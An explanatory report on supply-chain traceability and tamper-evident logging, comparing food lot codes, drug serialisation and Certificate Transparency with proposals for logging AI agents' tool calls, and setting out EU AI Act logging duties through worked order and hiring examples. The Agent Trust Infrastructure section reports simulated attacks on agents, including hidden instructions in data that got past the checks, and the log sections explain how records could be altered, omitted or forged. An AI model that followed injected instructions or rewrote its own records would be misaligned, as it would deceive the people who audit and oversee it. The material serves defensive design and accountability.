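Lot codes could have shortened only part of the 33 days, because investigators had to work out which food was responsible before it made sense to trace its source. It can take six weeks for officials to link a sick person to a Cyclospora outbreak. In Michigan, investigators analysed what 190 people had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90% reported eating iceberg lettuce.

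A precise trace doesn't always lead to a narrow recall. CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026) quotes the company as saying the trace pointed to one independent farm with less than 1% of the US iceberg supply. The company still withdrew all its iceberg lettuce from the region. That was reasonable, since nearby farms could share a source of contamination that lot codes don't record.

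### Serial numbers on medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2013, tracks most prescription medicines by individual package, not just by lot. Freyr, a compliance consultancy, describes the barcode on each package, which contains a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. A package's route to a pharmacy looks like this:

1. The manufacturer assigns serial number 1001 to a bottle and packs it in a case.
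2. It sells the case to a wholesaler and sends an electronic record of the sale that includes the bottle's serial number.
3. The wholesaler checks that the record matches the delivery. Without the record, it isn't allowed to accept the medicine.
4. The wholesaler sells the bottle to a pharmacy and sends its own record of that sale.
5. If the pharmacy suspects a fake, it sends the manufacturer a verification request, which asks whether the manufacturer issued that serial number for that product.

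Companies commonly send the data in EPCIS (Electronic Product Code Information Services), a standard format for recording what moved, when, where and why, such as "bottle 1001, 3 November, Ohio warehouse, shipping". EPCIS can also record which bottles are in which case, or which ingredients went into a new product. FDA may use EPCIS for its food system but can't require food companies to adopt it.

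A wholesaler usually scans the case and relies on the manufacturer's list of what is inside. If the list is wrong, the wholesaler's record is wrong too, and the error may go unnoticed until a pharmacy opens the case.

Until November 2023, each seller also passed on the history of earlier sales. Each seller now sends only the record of its own sale, and companies must be able to help reconstruct the route if the FDA asks. This is close to the old one-step rule for food, except that a serial number connects the steps and the manufacturer's name is on the bottle.

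### Separate records or one database

When each company keeps its own records, there is no central store of everyone's sales for a thief to steal or a competitor to search, but nobody can see a package's full route until every company has answered. A counterfeiter could also copy serial number 1001 onto a hundred fake bottles. The manufacturer would confirm to each pharmacy that it had issued the number, and might not notice the repetition.

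The European Union uses linked databases to detect duplicate serial numbers on medicine packages. A pharmacy checks a package's serial number and marks it as dispensed, so a second package with the same number triggers an alert. The alert doesn't identify which package is genuine, because the fake may have been sold first.

The US rule that companies must refuse medicine without a sales record is a strong incentive to share data, and it needs no central collector. It also explains why FDA has introduced the requirements slowly, since a faulty data connection could keep a real medicine from a patient. The electronic, package-level requirements were due in November 2023. FDA first allowed a year for companies to stabilise their systems, and then set separate dates:

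| Company | Exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more staff | 27 November 2025 |
| Smaller pharmacies | 27 November 2027 |

Only pharmacists and pharmacy technicians count toward the staff limit that defines a smaller pharmacy. The exemption for these pharmacies was due to end last month, but FDA extended it in August while it assesses whether they can comply. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) describes package-level tracing as persistently difficult, particularly for pharmacies with little money for new systems. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* also exempts the pharmacies' trading partners where applicable, so a wholesaler that is ready may still have customers that can't exchange the data.

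### Lot codes for tool results

The same method could work for AI agents. Suppose every tool result gets a lot code, and any output that uses the result has to list that code. For the order, the records would look like this:

| Output | Its code | Codes it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stock tool's reply | stk-1 | |
| Supplier's confirmation | sup-1 | stk-1 |
| Supplier's bill | sup-2 | stk-1 |
| Payment company's charge | pay-1 | sup-2 |
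| Buyer's monthly spending report | buy-1 | pay-1 |

As with food, a company would keep a result's code if it forwarded the result unchanged, and would assign a new code if it summarised the result or combined it with something else.

When the stock company learns that customers have misread its new unit, it can publish the codes of every reply it has sent since the change. The supplier finds stk-1 in its records and stops the delivery if it hasn't left. The payment company can find and refund the charge, and the buyer can correct its spending report. The buyer doesn't have to wait for the supplier, because the confirmation it received lists stk-1.

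PROV's wasDerivedFrom can express the same links, but a lot code is attached to the output, so whoever holds the output can check it against a recall notice without access to another company's records. The recall also reaches people who don't know they have a problem. Other customers may have ordered twelve times too much that week, and the stock company could find all of them from one buyer's complaint.

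Some of the work would be easier for AI systems than for food, because software can copy a code into a record automatically, whereas a warehouse worker has to scan a case. A supplier's agent that handled 5,000 orders a day with 30 tool results each would produce 150,000 codes, which would take very little storage.

### Blended inputs and free copies

The processor knows which two lots went into the tank, but an agent's software can't determine which results in the model's context affected the output. The safe choice is to list them all, like a warehouse that lists every lot a shipment might contain, but the lists quickly become too broad to use.

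Suppose one tool result in 1,000 is faulty and an agent's output lists 40 results. The chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. If another agent combines 40 such outputs, each based on different results, its output depends on 1,600 results, and the chance rises to about 80%. Recalling everything that depends on a faulty result would therefore mean recalling most of the second agent's work, even if few of the faults affected it.

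Just as the processor cleans its tank, companies could limit this by having an agent start each order with an empty context. The agent then couldn't carry a faulty result from one order to the next unless it had saved the result in a memory file. The food rule also exempts some foods after a treatment that reduces germs, such as cooking. The equivalent for an agent would be a check that makes an earlier fault harmless. If the supplier's software compared the total with 500 times the list price, later outputs might no longer need to list the stock tool's reply. But just as cooking lettuce would kill bacteria without removing a piece of glass, the check would cover only errors in the total.

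It is also harder to know when a recall of information is complete. The processor made 4,000 bags and can count how many it has accounted for, but anyone can copy a tool result any number of times, with or without its code, and deleting one copy leaves the others in use. An agent can also omit an input without creating a discrepancy like the missing 400 kg. A faulty figure in a shared file can go on producing new errors for years, whereas salad spoils within weeks.

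A code can be genuine even when the content isn't. If a dishonest supplier changed "500 cartons" to "500 items" and kept the code stk-1, the stock company would confirm that it had issued stk-1, just as a manufacturer would confirm a copied serial number. The verification request would have to include a hash of the reply so the stock company could check the text as well as the code.

Exempting small companies would also be riskier for AI systems than for food. FDA estimated that the food rule's exemptions cover 63% of produce farms but only 1% of covered produce sales, and argued that they wouldn't limit tracing. A small farm can grow only a limited amount of food, but a developer with no revenue can publish a tool that thousands of companies' agents call every day, so an exemption based on sales could leave out the source of a very large recall.

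## Tamper-evident logs: Certificate Transparency and agent records

In a dispute over the order, the stock company could change "carton" to "item" in its log and blame the supplier for the extra goods. An ordinary log would show no sign of the change, but if the log were tamper-evident, anyone who held an earlier summary of it could detect the change.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

The summary is a hash, or fingerprint, of the log's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a 32-byte hash, and changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash. A company can sign a hash with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

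In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If the stock company changes entry 1, h₁ changes and no longer matches the rest of the chain. But the company could recalculate every later hash in seconds and sign the new ones with its own key. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone outside the company kept one of the old hashes. A supplier that holds h₃ can detect a change to any of the first three entries, but needs a newer hash to detect a change to the fourth.

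### Proofs from an eight-entry tree

Checking entry 1 against the end of a long chain means going through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains.

```
                    root
             /               \
         h1234               h5678
        /     \             /     \
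      h12     h34         h56     h78
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose entry 3 is the reservation of 500 cartons and an investigator already has the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the stock company supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The investigator then does the following:

1. Hash the entry to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
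3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the company had changed "carton" to "item", the result wouldn't match. The investigator doesn't need to read the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The company can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose the supplier saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The company now sends it h1234, h56 and h78. The supplier hashes the first two together and compares the result with the old root. It then calculates H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) and compares that with the new root. If the company had changed any of the first six entries, it couldn't send hashes that pass both checks.

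### DigiNotar and the origin of public logs

The largest system built on these proofs protects web certificates. A certificate authority (CA) checks who controls a web address and signs a certificate for it. Browsers use the certificate to confirm they have reached the real site. Browsers traditionally accepted a certificate for any site from any CA they trusted, so an attacker who broke into one CA could impersonate almost any website.

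This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in 2011. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, dated the first breach to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. The intruder issued 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. One was for google.com, and DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, checked its status between 4 and 29 August. The attack became public on 29 August, 50 days after the first false certificate, and DigiNotar later went bankrupt.

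Nobody could determine from DigiNotar's own logs how many false certificates existed, because the absence of a suspicious entry didn't prove that nothing suspicious had happened. The company generally kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes Fox-IT's finding that someone had tampered with the logs.

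Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the hack as the motivation for Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs run by several independent organisations. It works like this:

1. A CA submits a certificate to the logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree.
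3. The website presents the certificate and its timestamps to visitors' browsers.
4. The browser refuses the certificate if it has too few timestamps.
5. Monitors read the logs and alert website owners to new certificates for their domains.

Browsers introduced the requirement in stages. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome applied it in 2015 to certificates with extended identity checks, in 2016 to those from Symantec's CAs, and then to all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). A CA that doesn't log its certificates can now sell very few of them. A US rule creates a similar incentive by requiring wholesalers to refuse medicine that arrives without a sales record.

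### Split histories and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different people, which engineers call equivocation. The operator might show a website's owner a tree without the false certificate, and show the attacker's victims a tree that includes it. Both trees would pass every inclusion check, and each could grow consistently for years. The equivocation is discovered only when someone compares the two roots.

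A witness makes that comparison routine. It signs a log's new root only after checking a proof that the new tree extends the last one it signed. Suppose investigators accept a root only if two of three agreed witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting histories accepted, a log would need two signatures for each, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

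Witnesses don't judge whether entries are correct, so a log also needs monitors that read them.

### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. That address belongs to a Cloudflare service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused them.

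The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them for more than 18 months, even though it runs a log and offers its customers a monitoring service. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because it hadn't built good enough filters for the huge number of certificates it manages. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the issue on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two private reports before responding on 3 September to a public one, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025).

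Once people checked the logs, they found the certificates quickly. Cloudflare had a list of nine within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and people replying to Zhang soon found other faulty Fina certificates, including one for an address assigned to Oracle.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require logging and Fina could have left the certificates out.

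Cloudflare could at least recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had requested, but a monitor reading only the stock company's log would have nothing to compare the 500 cartons with.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to disputes between companies whose agents work together. The software records each tool call in a structured entry that covers the action the agent proposed, any rule or person that approved it, what ran and what changed. The entry also identifies the information and code the agent used and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

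The delegation field includes the hash of the request in the caller's log. If all the companies used the recorder, the supplier's entry would contain the hash of the buyer's, and the stock company's would contain the hash of the supplier's. An investigator could use these hashes to join the records, as with a trace-id, and to check that nobody had changed the earlier entries.

The recorder links entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. It then combines the batch's root, M, with the previous combined root:

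Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes R on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. This is an outside anchor, a dated copy of the summary that the company can't change.

The threat model assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's computer and tries to rewrite the log. The design protects entries anchored before the takeover, but the attacker can alter entries not yet anchored and write whatever they like afterwards. With one event a second and an anchor every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of earlier activity is exposed.

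To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Attack | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect edits to the last entry or its deletion, because no later entry contained its hash. The results mostly confirm that the software works as expected from the mathematics. Nobody has yet compared this design with one that uses signed summaries or a timestamping service instead of a blockchain.

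Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network connected to the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the tests used simulated work, though five real runs of a coding agent showed a similar pattern. This overhead is unlikely to deter companies.

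Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a neutral log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one in advance. The supplier and the stock company could do this in their contract. The buyer and the stock company have no contract, so a public anchor would be more useful to them.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) concentrates on stopping bad requests before they cause harm. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and shares only its public key with partners. Software outside the language model checks who sent a request, whether the agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions, and whether it may take the action. The software adds each allowed action to a signed hash chain.

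The threat model includes outsiders, stolen certificates, malicious insiders and swapped models. Nguyen and Husain simulated 14 attacks, using five different models as the agents. The checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some of these results from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Attacks that hid instructions in data succeeded about as often as they did without the checks. The checks added about 174 microseconds to a request.

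None of this improvement came from the log, which only records events. In a short separate test, the log exposed every changed field and forged signature, but not the deletion of its last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Nguyen and Husain also acknowledge that whoever holds the signing key could write a whole new history. In the order example, the stock company would hold that key. Nguyen and Husain suggest outside anchors or independent witnesses as a remedy, but haven't built either.

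Two details would also have to change to support the order. The simulation lets organisations read each other's data but not write to it, so it would block the stock reservation. The log stores a hash of what the agent sent to a tool but nothing about the reply, so the supplier's log would have no record of "500 reserved".

### SCITT: receipts for any signed statement

Companies can check each other's logs more easily if they use a common format. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, published one in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to any signed statement about a product.

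It would suit the stock company's change of unit, which no trace of the order would include:

1. The stock company signs a notice: "From today, `reserve_stock` counts cartons of 12."
2. It sends the notice to a transparency service, an organisation that runs a log.
3. The service checks the signature and its own published rules, adds the notice to the log and returns a receipt.
4. The supplier checks the receipt with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

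The receipt is a signed inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues give a sample receipt for an eight-entry tree, which contains three hashes, like the proof above. In a dispute, the receipt would help show that the stock company had announced the change, and so help settle whether the supplier could have foreseen the error. It wouldn't show that anyone at the supplier read the notice.

Like a signature, a receipt doesn't prove that a statement is true. A company can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues respond that customers should reject statements without receipts. That approach worked for web certificates because a few browser makers could impose it on everyone, but no equivalent group controls which tools agents may call.

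The architecture is now a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of IETF standards. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that a companion standard for software interfaces is in final editing. It also lists 39 related documents, 15 of which mention agents in their titles, but these are individual proposals that the working group hasn't adopted. Some are far from complete. For example, IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposal for public logs of agents, leaves the roles of witnesses and monitors to a later version.

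Proposals also differ on what to record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes recording the model's reasoning, which the Flight Recorder leaves out. For the order, that reasoning might show how the supplier's agent understood "500 reserved".

### TRACE: evidence from the processor

ATI relies on the agent's computer to report accurately which model it is running. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) uses special processors to measure the software and sign the result, which makes the report much harder to falsify. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it would take over TRACE from the security company OPAQUE, which had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

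A TRACE record links the processor's measurement to the model, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's tool calls. Companies can register these records in a public log using SCITT. OPAQUE's chief executive says that, if TRACE is widely adopted, people can prove what agents "actually did" (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*).

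The example in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* represents an agent's tool calls as one hash and a count of 3. For the order, a similar record could show that the supplier's agent ran an approved model and made two calls. If the supplier kept the full transcript, an investigator could use the hash to check it. Without the transcript, nobody could learn from the record that the stock tool counted cartons.

TRACE is still at an early stage. Its June release was a developer preview, and its makers warned that incompatible changes were possible before version 1.0. Developers downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many companies use it.

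### Altered, omitted, false and conflicting entries

All four logs in the order example are kept honestly. If the stock company wanted to avoid blame, it could alter its entry after the delivery, omit the entry from the start, or write a false one that recorded "500 items". A fourth problem, conflicting logs, can arise even if both companies are honest. The stock company's log might record that it confirmed 500 cartons, while the supplier's records that it received confirmation of 500 items.

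Hash chains and outside anchors deal mainly with alteration. For the other problems, the two companies can use a countersigned receipt:

1. The stock company sends its reply, "500 cartons reserved for S-2207, total $12,000", with its signature.
2. The supplier checks the text and signs the same reply.
3. Each company keeps a copy with both signatures.

The table shows whether an investigator could detect each problem.

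| Problem | Hash chain | Outside anchor | Countersigned receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | Yes, if an outsider kept a hash that covers it | Yes, if the company anchored the entry before changing it | Yes, the supplier has the original text |
| Omitted entry | No | No | Yes, the supplier has a receipt with no matching entry |
| False entry | No | No | Only if it differs from the receipt |
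| Conflicting entries | No | No, though it shows when each company committed to its version | Yes, if the receipt covers the disputed detail |

The receipt must include the unit, or both companies could sign it and still disagree about what it meant. If the receipt included "500 cartons", the supplier's software could compare it with the order and withhold its signature. This would catch the original mistake before the goods left the warehouse, which neither a chain nor an anchor could do.

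The supplier might also take the stock company's signed reply and never return its own signature. The stock company can prevent this by holding the goods until the signature arrives.

Two companies that collude can sign a false receipt. An anchor would help if they signed it only after the dispute began, because they couldn't produce an anchor dated before the delivery. It wouldn't expose a false receipt that they had signed and anchored at the time.

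### Keeping contents private

A company can publish a hash without publishing the entry, but short entries are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a quantity and a unit, a rival that obtains its hash could hash every quantity from 1 to 10,000 in both items and cartons, 20,000 attempts in all, and find the match almost instantly. Publishing only the root of a Merkle tree doesn't fully solve this, because the proof for entry 3 includes h4, the hash of what may be another customer's order.

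The usual remedy is to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. The company gives the value only to people who are allowed to check that entry. ATI's hashes of what agents send to tools would need this protection too, since many tool calls contain only a name or a number.

Agent Flight Recorder stores the full entries encrypted, outside the log. Each entry has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. But the system derives every key in a batch from one batch key. If a court ordered the company to hand over that key, the recipient could read the whole batch.

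A log leaks some information even if nobody reads its entries. If a company anchors its log once every 100 events, a competitor can count the anchors and estimate how busy the company's agents are.

### Deleting what a log has recorded

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a company to delete personal data, but deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log looks like tampering. Most designs therefore keep only a hash of each entry in the log and store the contents elsewhere. The company can then delete the contents, or the key needed to read them, without changing the log.

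In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting an entry's key does not permanently delete the entry if the company still has the batch key or the master secret used to derive it, because the company can use either to calculate the entry's key again. To delete one entry permanently, the company has to replace both and re-encrypt the entries it wants to keep.

The remaining hash can also be a problem. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, one of the individual proposals published through the IETF, would let a company remove a field before signing a record but keep the SHA-256 hash of the original value. If the field held a nine-digit identity number, an ordinary computer could try all billion possibilities within minutes. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this, if the company deleted that value along with the number. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether deleting keys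 satisfies GDPR, because the answer depends partly on the country and on what someone could still link to a person.

Deletion also limits what an investigator can prove. If the stock company deleted its entry before the buyer complained, an investigator could use the anchored hash to prove that an entry had existed, but not that it said "carton". If the supplier had kept a copy of the entry with its random value, the investigator could hash that copy to confirm it was genuine.

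## Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, only AI systems classified as high-risk will have to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them will have to keep those records. Most of these systems qualify as high-risk because they have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others qualify because they are medical devices or other products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products.

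Most of the duties apply to two kinds of company, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For example, an employer that buys CV-screening software is a deployer, and the company that sells the software is the provider.

None of the logging duties applies yet. The earliest were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its preamble lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay.

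Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a CV-screening system in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without adding logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

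### Who has to log what

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The provider decides which events meet that description.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in street camera footage. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result.

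For other systems, engineers have to work out for themselves what the logs should contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each output with details about it, and using a unique run identifier to reconstruct how the provider produced a model. That identifier links records within the provider's own development work, so it wouldn't help anyone find the matching entry in another company's logs.

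*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep their logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Both rules cover only logs the company controls, so an employer may have no logs to keep if its CV-screening system runs on the provider's servers.

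Six months is short compared with the time some regulators have to act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can use its powers over the systems it supervises for five years after an infringement. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order a company to retain data, but an order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

Companies may also struggle to find the logs they have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

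*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider to give an authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, also gives authorities access to the provider's documentation and training data, and to its source code if other methods prove insufficient. Authorities can propose joint investigations of systems that present a serious risk in two or more EU countries.

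Only authorities have these rights. Neither an employer nor a rejected applicant can use Article 21 to read a supplier's log, although Article 86 entitles some people to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output.

### A hiring process with three suppliers

Suppose an employer in the EU uses newly released software from three companies to fill a job in March 2028. A screening company's system scores CVs, and a scheduling company's agent arranges interviews. Before offering an interview, the agent sends the applicant's name and date of birth to a checking company's API (a service that other software can call), which searches court records.

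One applicant scores 82 out of 100, well above the cut-off. The checking company's search then returns a fraud conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name and date of birth. The agent drops the applicant, and the employer sees only "not scheduled".

| Company | Its reference | Time in its log | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening company | SCR-5521 | 09:58 UTC | Scored application 82; passed it on |
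| Checking company | K-0093 | 09:56 UTC | Searched name and date of birth; one match |
| Scheduling company | T-310 | 11:00 Central European Time | Received match; offered no interview |

The CV-screening system is almost certainly high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as a system that scores CVs usually does. Whether the other two systems are high-risk depends on what the software does.

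| System | Probably high-risk? | Who holds the log | What the log must contain | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Yes | Screening company, and the employer if it receives a copy | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with no list of fields | Normally six months |
| Scheduling agent | Not if it only books times; probably if it filters applicants | Scheduling company | As for CV screening if high-risk; otherwise nothing | Normally six months if high-risk; otherwise none |
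| Background-check API | Not if it only searches a database; probably if it uses AI to evaluate applicants | Checking company | As for CV screening if high-risk; otherwise nothing | Normally six months if high-risk; otherwise none |

The table covers only the AI Act. Employment or data-protection law may require a company to keep some of these records longer or delete them sooner.

### When the duty and the log separate

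The scheduling agent here also drops applicants who fail the check. If the scheduling company sells it for that purpose, the company is the provider of a high-risk system and has to build in logging. If the company instead sells a simple calendar assistant and the employer adds the instruction to drop people with a conviction, the employer may become the provider. *Article 25* gives the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

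The employer would then have to keep the agent's logs, but only those under its control, and the agent runs on the scheduling company's servers. The scheduling company would hold the log but would no longer be the provider. The Omnibus requires that company to cooperate closely with the new provider and offer the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect, which might include the log. This duty does not apply if the scheduling company clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which it could do with one sentence in its terms of sale.

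Agents are especially likely to cause this problem because one agent can do many jobs. The same agent could book meeting rooms for one customer and reject job applicants for another. The Act has no separate risk category for agents, so their classification depends on their intended purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only under emerging technologies, in a list of codes for the organisations that assess AI systems.

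### Joining the three hiring logs

An authority that obtains all three logs still has to establish that SCR-5521, K-0093 and T-310 concern the same application. The Act doesn't require a shared identifier, synchronised clocks or a common format, whereas US rules for share trading and food tracing prescribe fields for each event. Even the Act's detailed list for biometric systems, which requires dates and times, sets no standard for clock accuracy.

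In the example, the check took place at 09:59, but the checking company's clock was three minutes slow. The check therefore appears in the logs before the CV score, and an investigator might wrongly suspect that the conviction had affected the score. The scheduling company's entry also looks an hour later than it was until someone converts the time zone.

An investigator could match the records by the applicant's name if all three logs contain it. But data-protection law encourages companies to leave names out of logs or replace them with codes, and each company would normally choose its own codes.

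The applicant may also take months to learn about the false match. By October 2028, the screening company could have deleted its entry without breaking the six-month rule. If the API only searches a database, the AI Act would have let the checking company delete K-0093 the next day, even though K-0093 may be the only record of which conviction the search found.

Companies could solve much of this by contract. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI models, tools, services or components for it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the scheduling agent is high-risk and uses the checking company's API, its provider needs such an agreement with the checking company. The agreement could also require both companies to record T-310 in their logs, keep the logs for a year and set their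 clocks by the same source.

They don't have to, because the agreement only has to cover what the provider needs to comply. The screening company wouldn't be part of the agreement either, since the employer bought its system separately.

The Omnibus made companies liable to fines for breaching these duties and added AI models to the list of supplied items. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported both changes while parliamentary officials were still negotiating them. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. An agent could therefore depend on a free background-check tool that no agreement covers.

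System logs can also miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture well. It proposes a minimum record of how people and AI systems interact. For the rejected applicant, this record might show whether anyone at the employer saw the match and could have overruled the agent. An investigator would still need a way to connect the record to K-0093.

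### Serious incidents

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, which generally means one that affects people in several EU countries. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

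Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring, can also be serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit this to breaches that significantly affect rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A single false match wouldn't qualify, but a checking system within a high-risk system might if it regularly confused people whose names came from a particular region.

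The draft counts a malfunction as a direct or indirect cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, the false match and the agent's response to it both caused the rejection, just as the supplier and the stock company both had a κ close to 1 for the carton error. The scheduling company would have to investigate the incident and its own agent, but Article 73 gives it no right to see the checking company's log.

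A provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. The draft treats changes to log files as a sign of such an alteration. But Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs, so an authority may be unable to tell whether the provider changed an entry.

Reports about one incident can also go to different authorities. If the screening company built its system on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office, while the scheduling company would normally report to a national authority. The AI Office must pass relevant information to the authority in the provider's country, which may not be the country where the applicant lives.

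Sources differ on when incident reporting starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, since the Omnibus didn't change the date for that article. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The bank's dates are probably right in practice, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply until then.

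### How much of the order the Act covers

The Act would not require any of the four companies to log the order for 500 items, keep a log for six months or report the overcharge. Buying goods, reserving stock and charging a customer aren't Annex III uses, and none of the software is a safety component. The two companies' agents are AI systems but not high-risk ones, and the stock tool and the payment service may not use AI at all.

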